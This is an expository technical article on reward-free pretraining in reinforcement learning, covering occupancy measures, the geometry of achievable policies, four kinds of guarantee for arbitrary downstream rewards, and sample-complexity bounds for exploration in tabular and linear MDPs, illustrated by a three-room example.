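# What reward-free pretraining guarantees for arbitrary downstream rewards

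## What it means to be ready for any reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The designer assigns a number, the reward, to each situation the agent can be in, and the agent learns to maximize its total reward. Normally the designer chooses the reward before training starts. In reward-free pretraining, the agent explores its environment, or learns from recordings of it, before anyone has decided what it should achieve. One motive is to avoid retraining the agent from scratch whenever the reward is revised, which takes a lot of experience. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues point out in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that designers often reach a usable reward by trial and error.

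*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) describes an agent that can solve any task in its environment immediately, with no further learning or planning. But "ready for any reward" has at least four meanings, and proving one usually doesn't prove the others. Distinguishing them requires a few definitions and some geometry.

### An environment without its reward

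The standard model of an environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a distribution μ over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward r. The next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent in reward-free pretraining interacts only with a rewardless MDP, the term that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith et al., 2019) uses for an MDP without r.

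A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state under π is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state on, and the Q-value of a state and action is the same sum when the agent takes that action first and follows π afterwards.

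This section and later ones use a small environment, the three-room example, for their calculations. The agent starts in a hub and makes one choice. Action 1 leads to room A and action 2 to room B. Action 3 leads to A or C with probability 0.5 each. Action 4 leads to B with probability 0.6 and to C with probability 0.4, so no action is certain to reach C. The agent then stays permanently in the room it reaches.

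### Return is linear in the reward

The occupancy measure of a policy is the share of discounted time it spends in each state:

ρ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. With γ = 0.9 and action 3, the first step is in the hub and has weight 0.1. The later steps have a total weight of 0.9, divided equally between A and C, so the occupancy is 0.1 for the hub, 0.45 for A, 0 for B and 0.45 for C.

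The return, meaning the expected discounted sum of rewards from the start, is then an inner product, the sum over all states of each state's occupancy times its reward.

(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ)] = Σₛ ρ(s) r(s)

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) gives a short proof that exchanges the sum over time with the sum over states, which is valid because discounting makes the series converge. The result is important because it separates ρ, which contains everything about the environment and the policy, from r, which contains everything about the task, so an agent can learn ρ without knowing r.

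In the three-room example, every policy puts a weight of 0.1 on the hub and 0.9 on the room where the agent ends up. Dropping the hub term and the factor of 0.9 doesn't change how policies rank, so from here on, "return" in the example means the expected reward per step in the room where the agent ends up.

Two quantities related to the occupancy measure recur throughout the field, the successor measure and successor features. The successor measure is the expected discounted time a policy spends in each state, starting from a given state and action. For action 3 in the hub at γ = 0.9, it is 1 for the hub and 4.5 each for A and C. (Some papers start counting one step later, but the difference doesn't matter here.) Multiplying the successor measure M by a reward r gives the policy's Q-values, Q = M·r. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) builds on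 this measure. Successor features are a coarser summary. Given d numerical features φ(s) of each state, they are the expected discounted sum of each feature. With the features "in A" and "in B", the successor features of action 3 are 4.5 and 0, which leaves out the visits to C. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, applying the same weights to the successor features gives the Q-values.

### The achievable set and its corners

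No policy in the example spends all its time in C, so some occupancy measures are out of reach. A system of linear equations marks off those within reach. Write ρ(s, a) for the share of time in which the agent is in s and takes a. Then for every state s

Σₐ ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ ρ(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all state-action pairs (s′, a′). The time spent in a state equals the time due to starting there plus the discounted flow into it. Together with the requirement that no share is negative, these equations cut out a convex polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a convex polygon. This is the achievable set.

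Convexity means that between any two achievable occupancies lie only achievable ones. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, give two ways to realize the mixture λρ₁ + (1 − λ)ρ₂. The agent can toss a weighted coin once, at the start, and follow one of the two policies throughout. Or it can mix the two state by state, giving policy 1 the weight

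λρ₁(s) / (λρ₁(s) + (1 − λ)ρ₂(s)).

In a state that policy 1 visits often and policy 2 hardly ever, the agent mostly does as policy 1 would.

Now put a reward in. It is a linear function on the polytope, and a linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at some vertex, that is, at a corner. So each reward has an optimal policy at a vertex. In the other direction, Eysenbach and colleagues use a separation theorem from convex analysis to show that each vertex is optimal for some reward. All four actions in the example are vertices, and four rewards pick them out one by one:

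| Action | Probability of A, B, C | Return: 1 in A only | Return: 1 in B only | Return: 1 in C only | Return: 0.5 in B, 1 in C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.7** |

An agent that had practised only "go to A", "go to B" and "go to C" would have learned actions 1, 2 and 3 but not action 4, which is best for the last reward. Eysenbach and colleagues also use a three-state counterexample to show that optimal policies for single-target rewards need not include an optimal policy for a combination of targets.

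Whether vertices and deterministic policies coincide depends on whether the reward is a function of the room alone or also of the action. If a fifth action leads to A or B with probability 0.5 each, choosing it is a deterministic policy, but its occupancy lies halfway between those of actions 1 and 2, so no reward on rooms makes it the only best choice. A reward that also depends on the action can do so by assigning a high enough value to action 5. For state-action occupancies, *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) contains a proof that the vertices are exactly the occupancies of the deterministic policies. The achievable set is then the convex hull of these occupancies, as Karwowski, Bai and colleagues also state in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

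Many different rewards rank all policies in the same order (in the example, adding the same number to every room's reward doesn't change the ranking), and a finite list of vertices includes an optimal policy for every reward. But that list can still be impractically long. Eysenbach and colleagues put the number of vertices at up to |A| to the power |S|, which is about a trillion for 4 actions and 20 states.

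It also determines which objectives "any reward" excludes. For example, the optimum for "Spread your time as evenly as possible over the rooms" is a mixture, and no reward function has that mixture as its only optimum. Milosevic and Scherf treat such objectives, including exploration and imitation, as nonlinear functions on the same polytope. The guarantees below concern linear objectives.

### What pretraining can hand over

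Pretraining can produce different products, which leave different amounts of work to do once the reward is given. The simplest is a dataset of recorded transitions, or a model (an estimate of P) computed from them. Either one still requires planning. In Jin and colleagues' method, the agent explores for a number of episodes without reward, then a planner receives the reward and must plan without further interaction with the environment.

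Other products consist of behaviour. Skills are a collection of policies that act in recognizably different ways, which a later user can search, combine or train further. An initialization is a single starting point for further training. One pretraining run can yield both, so they are easily confused. Eysenbach and colleagues show that skills trained by a mutual-information objective generally miss some optimal policies. They also prove a separate result about the skills' average as an initialization, which a later section covers. A policy set comes with a stronger claim than skills do, namely that for each reward in some stated class, at least one of its policies does well.

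The last product is a reward-to-policy map. It turns a reward into a task vector z, a short list of numbers, and runs the corresponding policy π_z. People usually call this zero-shot RL. The difference between a policy set and a map is partly how much computation it takes to produce a policy for a new reward. In *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025) propose "instant extraction" as the strict standard, under which the work of producing a policy does not grow with the number of behaviours stored. They leave open when a search through stored policies stops being zero-shot. Touati and colleagues remark that the problem is easy without a limit on storage, because one could list all rewards up to some precision and learn an optimal policy for each.

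### Four promises

Regret is the best achievable return for a reward minus the return the agent obtains. With it, the four promises read as follows.

1. Near-optimal for every reward: *there exists* a dataset such that *for all* rewards with values between 0 and 1 *there exists* a policy, computable from that dataset alone, with regret at most ε.
2. Least worst-case cost after a stated adaptation: *there exists* an initialization such that *for all* rival initializations, its cost on its worst reward is no higher than the rival's cost on the rival's worst reward.
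3. Exactly optimal for a linear family: *there exists* a map such that *for all* rewards that are weighted sums of d fixed features, the policy it returns has regret zero.
4. Good on average: *there exists* a map whose return, averaged over a stated distribution of rewards, is high, ideally as high as any map of the same size can reach. There is no "for all rewards" in it.

In every finite environment, each reward has a good policy, so the existence of these policies tells us nothing about training. The guarantee is meaningful because the policies must all come from one dataset, fixed before the reward is known. It does not promise a single policy that is good for all rewards, which almost never exists. In the three-room example, the policy with the smallest worst-case regret chooses between actions 1 and 2 with equal probability, and its regret still reaches 0.5. No policy can do better,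 because none can spend more than half its time in A and also more than half in B.

Chance has a place in that order too. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, one dataset serves all rewards at once, including rewards that someone picks after seeing earlier results. Suppose the guarantee were only that for each reward, taken singly, the dataset fails with probability 5%. Then a user who tries a hundred rewards might meet five failures, and an adversary who has seen the data could go straight to one. (The price of the stronger guarantee, in episodes, is a matter for the next section.)

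The guarantee about adaptation compares initializations and sets no absolute bound ε. Eysenbach and colleagues define the cost as the regret left after adapting plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the adapted state distribution has moved from the initial one. The initialization with the lowest worst-case cost may still have a high cost. If the agent may not adapt at all, the coin toss between actions 1 and 2 is the best possible initialization but is far from optimal. If the agent may instead try all four actions without penalty once it knows the reward, every initialization is equally good. The relevance of such a result therefore depends on how realistic its adaptation procedure is.

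A guarantee for a linear family of rewards covers only weighted sums of the chosen features. Suppose an agent has the two features "in A" and "in B" and has found the optimal policy for every weighted sum of them. If it is then given a reward of 1 in C, the best fit from these features sets both weights to zero. All four actions look equally good, and the agent may well take action 1, with regret 0.5. Touati and Ollivier prove optimality for every bounded reward, provided that their learned representation is exact. In a finite environment, it can be exact once its dimension exceeds the number of states times the number of actions. A smaller representation loses information about the reward, and Touati and colleagues conclude that with d dimensions the policies are exactly optimal only for a d-dimensional family of rewards.

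An average can hide as much. Suppose the reward is "A only" or "B only" with probability 0.49 each and "C only" with probability 0.02, and the agent has stored just actions 1 and 2. Its average regret is 0.01, which looks excellent, and on the third reward it loses everything there was to gain. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, is explicit that a finite task vector must lump some rewards together, so that the real question is which ones. Di Ventura and colleagues state the goal as an optimal policy for all test rewards but write the objective as an average over them. The two agree if the agent can be optimal for every reward, and come apart as soon as it has to lump. (The average of the best attainable values, suitably normalized, is what Turner and colleagues call POWER.)

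Regret of at most ε on every reward implies average regret of at most ε under any distribution over those rewards. But average regret of at most ε under one distribution does not imply regret of at most ε on every reward, as the reward in C shows. In a world of three rooms, an agent can meet all the regret guarantees at once by storing four policies and choosing the right one for each reward. The differences between the guarantees matter when there are too many states to do this.

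Which promise a product can support depends on what happens after the reward arrives:

| Product | Work left when the reward arrives | Promise it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset or model | Planning | Near-optimal for every reward, if the data suffice (Jin and colleagues) |
| Skills | Search, combination or more training | None of the four by themselves; in the mutual-information case each skill is optimal for some reward (Eysenbach and colleagues) |
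| Initialization | The stated adaptation | Least worst-case cost, for that adaptation only (Eysenbach and colleagues) |
| Policy set | Comparing the stored policies | Near-optimal for every reward if the set reaches every vertex; exactly optimal for a linear family if it contains an optimal policy for each reward in the family |
| Reward-to-policy map | Computing a task vector | Exactly optimal for a linear family (Touati and colleagues); good on average over a stated distribution (Ollivier) |

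## Exploring without a reward in small environments

An agent can plan well for a later reward only if its data cover whatever that reward makes important. When an environment is small enough to keep a separate count for every state and action, theorists now know, up to constants and logarithms, how many episodes of exploration this takes. (The next section turns to environments whose states nobody can list.)

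The setting differs slightly from the one above. The agent acts in episodes of H steps, and its return is the undiscounted sum of its rewards. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return lies between 0 and H. With H = 10, an error of ε = 0.1 is therefore 1% of the largest possible return. Rewards and transition probabilities may both change from step to step. S and A now stand for the numbers of states and actions. The occupancy measure for a single step, ρₕ(s, a), is the probability that an agent following a given policy is in state s and takes action a at step h.

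Acting at random doesn't collect good enough data. Suppose an agent has four choices at each step, and only one sequence of ten actions leads to a certain state. A policy that follows the sequence reaches the state in every episode, while random choices reach it about once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues therefore have the agent learn how to reach each state before it collects the data it will plan with.

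### States worth reaching

Some states are hard to reach under any policy, and an agent would waste episodes trying to reach them. Jin and colleagues call a state s at step h δ-significant if some policy reaches it at that step with probability at least δ. In their example, the best policy for reaching one state succeeds with probability one in a million, so that state is insignificant at δ = 10⁻⁵. The state at the end of the ten-action sequence is significant for any δ because the right policy always reaches it.

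The agent can ignore insignificant states because they contribute little to any return. No policy reaches any one of them at a given step with probability above δ. There are at most S of them per step, and a wrong prediction in one causes an error of at most H. Over H steps the total error is at most H²Sδ, and setting δ = ε/(2SH²) limits it to ε/2. For S = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, δ is 1/20,000.

### Collecting the data

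For each state s and step h, the agent gives itself a reward of 1 for being in s at step h and 0 otherwise. A policy's expected return under this reward is its probability of being in s at step h, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the return learns to reach s at that step. Jin and colleagues run the EULER algorithm for N₀ episodes on each of these SH rewards and keep every policy it uses. If N₀ is large enough, the policies kept for a significant state reach it, on average, with at least half the highest probability any policy could achieve.

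EULER suits this job because its error bound shrinks when the best possible return is small. For a state that the best policy reaches with probability δ, EULER needs on the order of 1/δ episodes. Without this property, the bound would require on the order of 1/δ² episodes.

The agent then modifies each policy trained for s and h so that it picks its action in s at step h uniformly at random. To build the dataset, it runs N further episodes, each time drawing one of the stored policies at random. Let dₕ(s, a) be the probability that such an episode includes action a in state s at step h. For every significant state, every action and every policy,

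ρₕ(s, a) / dₕ(s, a) ≤ 2SAH.

The factors come from how the agent explores. It draws a policy trained for state s and step h with probability 1/(SH). That policy reaches s at step h with at least half the highest probability any policy can achieve, and then takes action a with probability 1/A.

The random action matters in the three-room example. We treat an episode as two steps, the hub and then a room, and leave out combinations that cannot occur, such as room A at step 1. The best policies for reaching A, B and C take actions 1, 2 and 3, never 4. But the hub also has an indicator reward, and the policies trained for it choose among the four actions at random. If the stored policies are mixed in equal parts, they take action 4 in 1 episode out of 16 and each of the other actions in 5 out of 16. With enough episodes, the agent can estimate where action 4 leads. A planner can then choose it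 for a reward function that gives 0.5 in B and 1 in C, although the agent never practised action 4 for any goal.

### From the data to a policy for any reward

The agent estimates each transition probability as the fraction of times that taking action a in state s at step h led to state s′. When the reward arrives, a planner treats these estimates as the true environment. It can use value iteration, which works backwards from the last step to find the best action in each state.

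The estimates may be badly wrong in insignificant states, so Jin and colleagues cannot prove that the model is accurate everywhere. They prove something weaker that is still sufficient. With high probability, for every policy and every reward at once, the return that the model predicts from the start of an episode is within ε of the true return. Write V for true returns, V̂ for predicted ones, π\* for the truly optimal policy and π̂ for the planner's choice. The regret splits into three terms:

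V(π\*) − V(π̂) = [V(π\*) − V̂(π\*)] + [V̂(π\*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The regret is the sum of three terms. The first and last are prediction errors for a single policy, each at most ε. The middle term compares two policies inside the model, and it is also at most ε because the planner's choice is within ε of the best policy there. The regret is therefore at most 3ε, and the agent can reduce this bound to ε by aiming for ε/3 from the start.

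The planner searches for the policy with the highest predicted return, so it tends to select policies whose returns are overestimated. Predictions that are accurate for all policies at once rule out a large overestimate anywhere in that search. Accuracy for each policy separately would not be enough.

The number of episodes follows from the same proof. At one step, the squared prediction error is at most the coverage ratio, of order SAH, times the model's squared error on the data, of order H²S/N. The square root of this bound, summed over H steps, is √(H⁵S²A/N), which falls to ε when N is about H⁵S²A/ε². Learning to reach the states takes another S⁴AH⁷/ε episodes. Both figures omit constants and logarithms, as do the other bounds in this section unless stated otherwise.

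### From H⁵ to H³

Running a separate learning algorithm for every state and step is a roundabout way to explore. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, reduce the model's errors directly. Their agent keeps an upper bound E on how far its predicted Q-values could be off, under any policy and any reward:

Eₕ(s, a) = min{H − h, (H − h)√(2β/n) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) maxᵦ Eₕ₊₁(s′, b)}

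Here n is the number of visits to the pair (s, a) at step h, p̂ is the estimated transition probability, β sets the confidence level, and the maximum is over the next action b. The first part measures uncertainty about the immediate transition, and the sum adds the uncertainty from later steps. In each episode the agent takes the actions with the largest E. It stops when the bound at the start state falls to ε/2, because the regret involves two prediction errors. This needs about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes when ε is small.

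A more careful treatment of variance removes the last extra factor of H. The variances along an episode add up to at most H², whereas bounding the variance at each of the H steps separately by H² gives a total of H³. To use the tighter bound, an algorithm would normally estimate the variance of future returns from observed rewards, which are unavailable here. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) instead uses an inequality that relies only on the transition probabilities. Its algorithm gives a state-action pair visited n times a bonus that shrinks like 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, and the bound drops to H³S²A/ε².

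Exponents of H are comparable across papers only when the papers scale rewards the same way. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists the same two results with H² and H in place of H⁴ and H³. This is consistent with a different convention, in which an episode's rewards sum to at most 1. Dividing all returns by H turns an error of Hε into ε, which removes a factor of H².

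### An environment that forces the cost

Jin and colleagues show that no method can succeed with far fewer episodes by constructing an environment that is hard to explore. The core of this environment is a single choice among A actions. Each action leads at random to one of 2n end states, where the agent stays. The probabilities are almost uniform, each equal to 1/(2n) shifted up or down by a fraction ε of itself, and the agent does not know the pattern of shifts for any action.

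There are exponentially many clearly different patterns. Jin and colleagues devise rewards on the end states for which an agent's near-optimal choices reveal the pattern behind each action. An agent that does well on all of these rewards must therefore have collected enough data to identify the patterns. Identifying one takes an amount of information proportional to n, but each try of the action provides only about ε² because the shifts are so small. So the agent needs on the order of n/ε² tries per action, or nA/ε² in total.

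The construction then places n copies of this choice at the ends of a branching tree, with n proportional to S. The agent can steer to any copy but sees only one per episode. Because a later reward could depend on passing through any particular copy, the agent must learn the probabilities for all of them, which raises the number of episodes needed to S²A/ε². The agent also stays in its end state for most of the episode, so a poor choice can lose up to H times as much reward. It therefore has to learn each copy to an accuracy of about ε/H, which multiplies the number of episodes by H².

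This lower bound, H²S²A/ε², was a factor of H below the best algorithm's upper bound. Its construction used transition probabilities that are the same at every step, whereas the algorithms allow them to change. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, close the gap by letting the agent wait at the top of the tree for as long as it chooses. Its departure time determines the step at which it reaches a copy, and the copy's transition probabilities at each step are independent of those at other steps. The rewards favor leaving at one particular time for one particular copy. Each episode provides data on only one departure time, so the agent faces about H/4 separate versions of the earlier problem, and the lower bound becomes H³S²A/ε². This settles a conjecture by Li, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration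 in Reinforcement Learning*, and shows that the algorithm of Ménard and colleagues is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

It is a worst-case result. Some environments of a given size need this many episodes, and others may need far fewer.

### Why "any reward" costs a factor S

In reward-agnostic exploration, the later reward comes from a limited list fixed in advance. If the list has only one reward, the agent in the hard environment needs to estimate only the average reward of an action, not the probability of reaching each end state. About 1/ε² tries of the action are enough for this, however many end states there are.

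Suppose an action leads to 100 end states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 10,000 times. If someone who has not seen the data picks 50 end states and puts a reward of 1 on each, the agent's estimate of the average reward will typically be off by 0.005. Someone who has seen the data can put the reward on the end states that came up more often than expected, which makes the estimate too high by about 0.04. Reducing this error to 0.005 takes about 64 times as many tries. In general, this error grows with the square root of the number of end states, and the number of tries needed grows in proportion to the number of end states. Ridel and Cohen use one inequality for a return function fixed beforehand and another for all return functions at once, and their leading terms differ by exactly this factor of S under the square root.

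Covering a list of N rewards takes more samples than covering one reward but fewer than covering every possible reward. The number of samples grows only with log N, because a misleading estimate is so unlikely for any single reward that only a very long list makes one likely. Once log N is about as large as S, the number of states, the list no longer takes fewer samples than covering every reward. For ten states, that means a list of roughly 22,000 rewards, ignoring constants.

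When the reward comes from a short list and ε is very small, Li and colleagues achieve a sample complexity of H³SA/ε². This equals the lower bound for an agent that learns a single task and sees its rewards throughout, so hiding the reward until exploration ends requires essentially no extra data in this setting. The extra factor of S comes from letting someone choose the reward freely after the data are collected.

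### One exploration policy that covers everything

Jin and colleagues' dataset comes from a large collection of policies, each meant to reach one place. Ridel and Cohen give a short argument that a single policy can cover everything, and more evenly. Suppose for now that every state is reachable at every step. Among all occupancy measures in the achievable set, take the one, ρ\*, that maximizes

Σ log ρₕ(s, a),

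summed over all states, actions and steps. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so ρ\* cannot neglect anything. Now compare it with the occupancy ρ of any other policy. Because the achievable set is convex, one can move a little way from ρ\* towards ρ without leaving it. This changes the objective at the rate Σ (ρ − ρ\*)/ρ\*. Since ρ\* is already the maximum, this rate cannot be positive. Each ρ\*/ρ\* equals 1 and there are SAH of them, which leaves

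Σ ρₕ(s, a) / ρ\*ₕ(s, a) ≤ SAH for every policy.

The indicator method only guarantees that each ratio is at most 2SAH, whereas here the sum of all the ratios is at most SAH.

In the three-room example, actions inside a room have no effect, so each room can be counted once. That leaves seven terms, four for the actions in the hub and three for the rooms. The maximum is at probabilities of about 0.23, 0.23, 0.28 and 0.26 for actions 1 to 4. With these probabilities, the ratios for a policy that always takes action 4 add up to 7. Under the mixture of indicator policies, they add up to about 20, mainly because that mixture rarely tries action 4.

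A bound on the sum of ratios leads to a bound on prediction errors. With N episodes of data from ρ\*, the error for a policy ρ is roughly Σ ρ/√(Nρ\*), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this by √(H²SA/N). This sketch leaves out how large later returns can be and the need to cover all rewards at once. Ridel and Cohen's theorems give bounds of H³SA/ε² episodes for a short list of rewards and H³S²A/ε² for every reward.

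The agent can't compute ρ\* directly, because the achievable set depends on transition probabilities it doesn't know. The objective is also minus infinity for every policy if some state is unreachable at some step. Ridel and Cohen's algorithm deals with both problems by giving the agent a changing reward of 1/(c + n) for each state, action and step, where n is the number of visits so far and c is a constant. The reward is therefore larger in places the agent has seldom visited. Over many episodes these rewards add up to approximately 1/ρ, the slope of the logarithm, while c limits the influence of places the agent can hardly reach. After each episode, an online learning algorithm designed for changing rewards adjusts the policy. The exploration policy is the average of all these policies.

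Because this is a single run, data from each episode can be used in all later ones. Finding the exploration policy takes about H⁴S²A/ε episodes, compared with H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε for Li and colleagues, who optimize a modified logarithm by running a learning algorithm repeatedly. The same policy works for a short list of rewards and for every reward, and data collection differs only in how long the agent then follows it.

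Maximizing the entropy of the state distribution is an older way to spread out visits. Jin and colleagues calculate that a number of episodes growing with S⁵ would be enough. Ridel and Cohen cite this number as a requirement, but Jin and colleagues say they do not claim it is necessary.

Ridel and Cohen's planner also subtracts a penalty wherever data are sparse, so that with high probability it does not overestimate the return of the policy it chooses. When this holds, the last term in the three-term split above cannot be positive, and the regret depends only on how well the data cover the optimal policy.

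### The number of episodes in a ten-state environment

With S = 10, A = 4, H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the leading term is H³S²A/ε² = 4 × 10⁷ episodes for every reward and H³SA/ε² = 4 × 10⁶ for a short list of rewards. The table adds the lower-order terms, which grow only as 1/ε. A dash means that Ridel and Cohen's comparison of the bounds lists no such term.

| Result | Rewards covered | Leading term | Lower-order term |
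|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Every reward | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 × 10¹² |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | Every reward | 4 × 10⁸ | – |
| Ménard and colleagues | Every reward | 4 × 10⁷ | – |
| Ridel and Cohen | Every reward | 4 × 10⁷ | 4 × 10⁷ |
| Li and colleagues | Short list | 4 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10¹³ |
| Ridel and Cohen | Short list | 4 × 10⁶ | 4 × 10⁷ |

The leading terms of the bounds show a tenfold saving from a short list of rewards, but neither algorithm for short lists is proven to achieve it at this accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's agent needs about 4 × 10⁷ episodes just to find its exploration policy, as many as Ménard and colleagues' algorithm needs to cover all rewards. The lower-order term in Ridel and Cohen's bound is smaller than the leading term only when ε is below 1/(SH), which is 0.01 here. For Li and colleagues' bound, the threshold is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge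 that a gap remains between their bound and the lower bound when the required accuracy is low.

With ten states, the agent has to learn 400 sets of transition probabilities, one for each combination of state, action and step, and forty million episodes give it about a million visits to each. If the probabilities were the same at every step, the leading term would drop by a factor of H, to 4 × 10⁶. Ridel and Cohen credit this rate to earlier work.

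None of these figures is a realistic estimate of how much exploration is needed in practice. The proof of Ridel and Cohen's bound for short lists multiplies the leading term by a constant of at least 3 × 10⁸ and by the cube of a logarithm. Nobody tried to make the constant small, so it is a poor guide to how the algorithm would perform. The bounds do establish how the required exploration grows. Halving ε quadruples the leading term. Doubling the number of states also quadruples it if the exploration has to cover every reward, but only doubles it for a short list of rewards.

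### Where the guarantee stops

The regret bound applies only to episodes that start the way exploration episodes did. If the agent later starts in a state it could hardly ever reach during exploration, its model there may be useless. The bound also limits the size of rewards, which matters when a rare outcome is extremely bad. Suppose no policy enters some disastrous state with probability above one in 100,000. At the size above, that state is insignificant, and the agent may never learn what leads to it. If rewards range from 0 to 1, this hardly affects the return. If the disaster is a million times worse than any ordinary outcome, it matters a great deal, but fitting it on that scale squeezes all ordinary rewards into a millionth of the range, and an ε of 0.1 is then far too large to guarantee anything about them.

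The guarantee also assumes that the environment stays the same. Suppose that after exploration every transition distribution shifts slightly, so that 1% of the probability moves to other states. The formula that Jin and colleagues use to compare two environments shows that, with H = 10, a policy's return can change by up to 0.45, more than four times the promised accuracy. More exploration beforehand wouldn't help, since the data describe the old environment. (Whether a dataset that someone else has already recorded is good enough is a separate question, for a later section.)

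The bounds limit the number of episodes, not the amount of computation. Ridel and Cohen estimate that a standard solver needs on the order of S⁶A³H³ operations for each update of the exploration policy, or 6 × 10¹⁰ in the ten-state case, and the algorithm makes one update per episode. They mention a reformulation that needs less computation. Planning takes far less, about HS²A = 4,000 multiplications here with value iteration. But the planner has to repeat this for every new reward, and with a million states it would take about 4 × 10¹³ multiplications each time.

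## Exploring without a reward when states cannot be listed

For ten states, the bounds above come to about forty million episodes. The number of possible 84 × 84 grayscale camera images with 256 brightness levels has about 17,000 digits. A robot arm's joint angles vary continuously, so S is infinite. A bound that grows with S² is useless in both cases. Counting visits also stops working, because the agent almost never sees the same image twice and nearly every count stays at zero or one.

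The agent therefore has to use what it has seen in some states to predict what will happen in others. That requires an assumption about how states resemble each other, and each guarantee below depends on its assumption being true.

### Features instead of counts

In a linear MDP, someone gives the agent d numerical features φ(s, a) of each state and action, and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of them:

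P(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a) μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a) μ_d(s′)

The agent knows φ but not the weights μ, which may change from step to step. In the basic version, the reward is also a weighted sum of the features. A low-rank MDP satisfies the same equation, but the agent doesn't know φ either and has only a list of candidate feature maps, one of which is correct.

The hub of the three-room example fits this definition with d = 3. Let the features of actions 1 to 4 be (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 0.6, 0.4), in that order. The agent sees these numbers but doesn't know which room each feature stands for. The features of action 4 equal −0.4 times those of action 1, plus 0.6 times those of action 2, plus 0.8 times those of action 3. Its transition probabilities must be the same combination of theirs, so an agent that has tried only the first three actions can work out where action 4 leads.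 An agent that kept separate counts for each action would have to try action 4 to learn this.

Linearity also means that, for any function V of the next state, the expected value of V(s′) is φ(s, a)·w, where w is the sum of μ(s′)V(s′) over next states. An agent can estimate the d numbers in w by regression for any such V, including the value function of a reward chosen later.

### Exploring where the regression is uncertain

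Wang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, turn the uncertainty of that regression into an exploration reward. For each step of the episode, the agent keeps a matrix Λ, the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the state-action pairs it has visited at that step. Its uncertainty about a pair is

u(s, a) = min{β √(φ(s, a)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ(s, a)), H},

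with β of order dH. If every pair had its own feature, the square root would be 1/√(n + 1) after n visits, much like a bonus based on counts. In the three-room example, after many tries n of each of actions 1 to 3, it is about 1/√n for those actions and 1.08/√n for action 4, which the agent has never taken.

The exploration reward is u/H, which lies between 0 and 1. Before each episode, the agent computes a policy for this reward by least-squares value iteration. Working backward from the last step, it fits weights that predict the next step's estimated values from φ, adds the reward and a further bonus of u, and caps the result at H. The policy picks the action with the highest capped value at each step. The agent then runs the policy and adds the new data to Λ, which lowers the reward in the directions it has just explored. When the real reward arrives, the planner repeats the calculation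 once on all the data, using the real reward in place of u/H.

The proof has three steps:

1. Each visit to a direction reduces the uncertainty there, and there are only d directions. Over K episodes, the agent's optimistic estimates of the exploration return therefore add up to at most about √(d³H⁴K), or √(d³H⁴/K) per episode.
2. Uncertainty never rises as data accumulate. After exploration, no policy can collect more than about √(d³H⁴/K) of the reward u/H.
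3. With high probability, the planner's Q-values are never too low, and at each step they are too high by at most 2u. The regret is then at most a constant times the total u that a policy can collect, which is H times the figure in step 2.

The regret is therefore of order √(d³H⁶/K), which falls to ε after d³H⁶/ε² episodes (again ignoring constants and logarithms), or 10¹¹ episodes for d = 10, H = 10 and ε = 0.1. This bound does not depend on the number of states, and one dataset works for every linear reward at once.

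### When only the optimal values are linear

The features of a linear MDP must encode the environment's transition dynamics, which makes them hard to construct. They would be easier to construct if they only had to express the optimal Q-values as a weighted sum. Wang and colleagues prove that this weaker assumption is not enough for sample-efficient reward-free exploration, even when the environment is deterministic.

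Wang and colleagues use a binary tree in which each sequence of actions leads to its own state. The bottom of the tree has 2^(H−2) state-action pairs. One of them, drawn at random, leads to a special state, and all the others lead to a dead end. In the special state, one of the two actions, also drawn at random, leads to the goal. The features in the tree are nearly perpendicular unit vectors that fit in a number of dimensions polynomial in H. They don't depend on the random draws, so the agent can't use them to learn which pair or action was drawn. The rewards are chosen so that the optimal Q-values are exactly linear in the features. These values are 0.5 along the path to the goal and at most 0.01 in absolute value elsewhere.

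An agent that explores for 2^H/100 episodes (about 10¹³ when H = 50) tests at most 4% of the pairs at the bottom, so it will probably never see the special state. The reward it receives later may reveal the path to that state, but does not depend on which of the two final actions is right. The agent has no data on those actions, so it has to guess.

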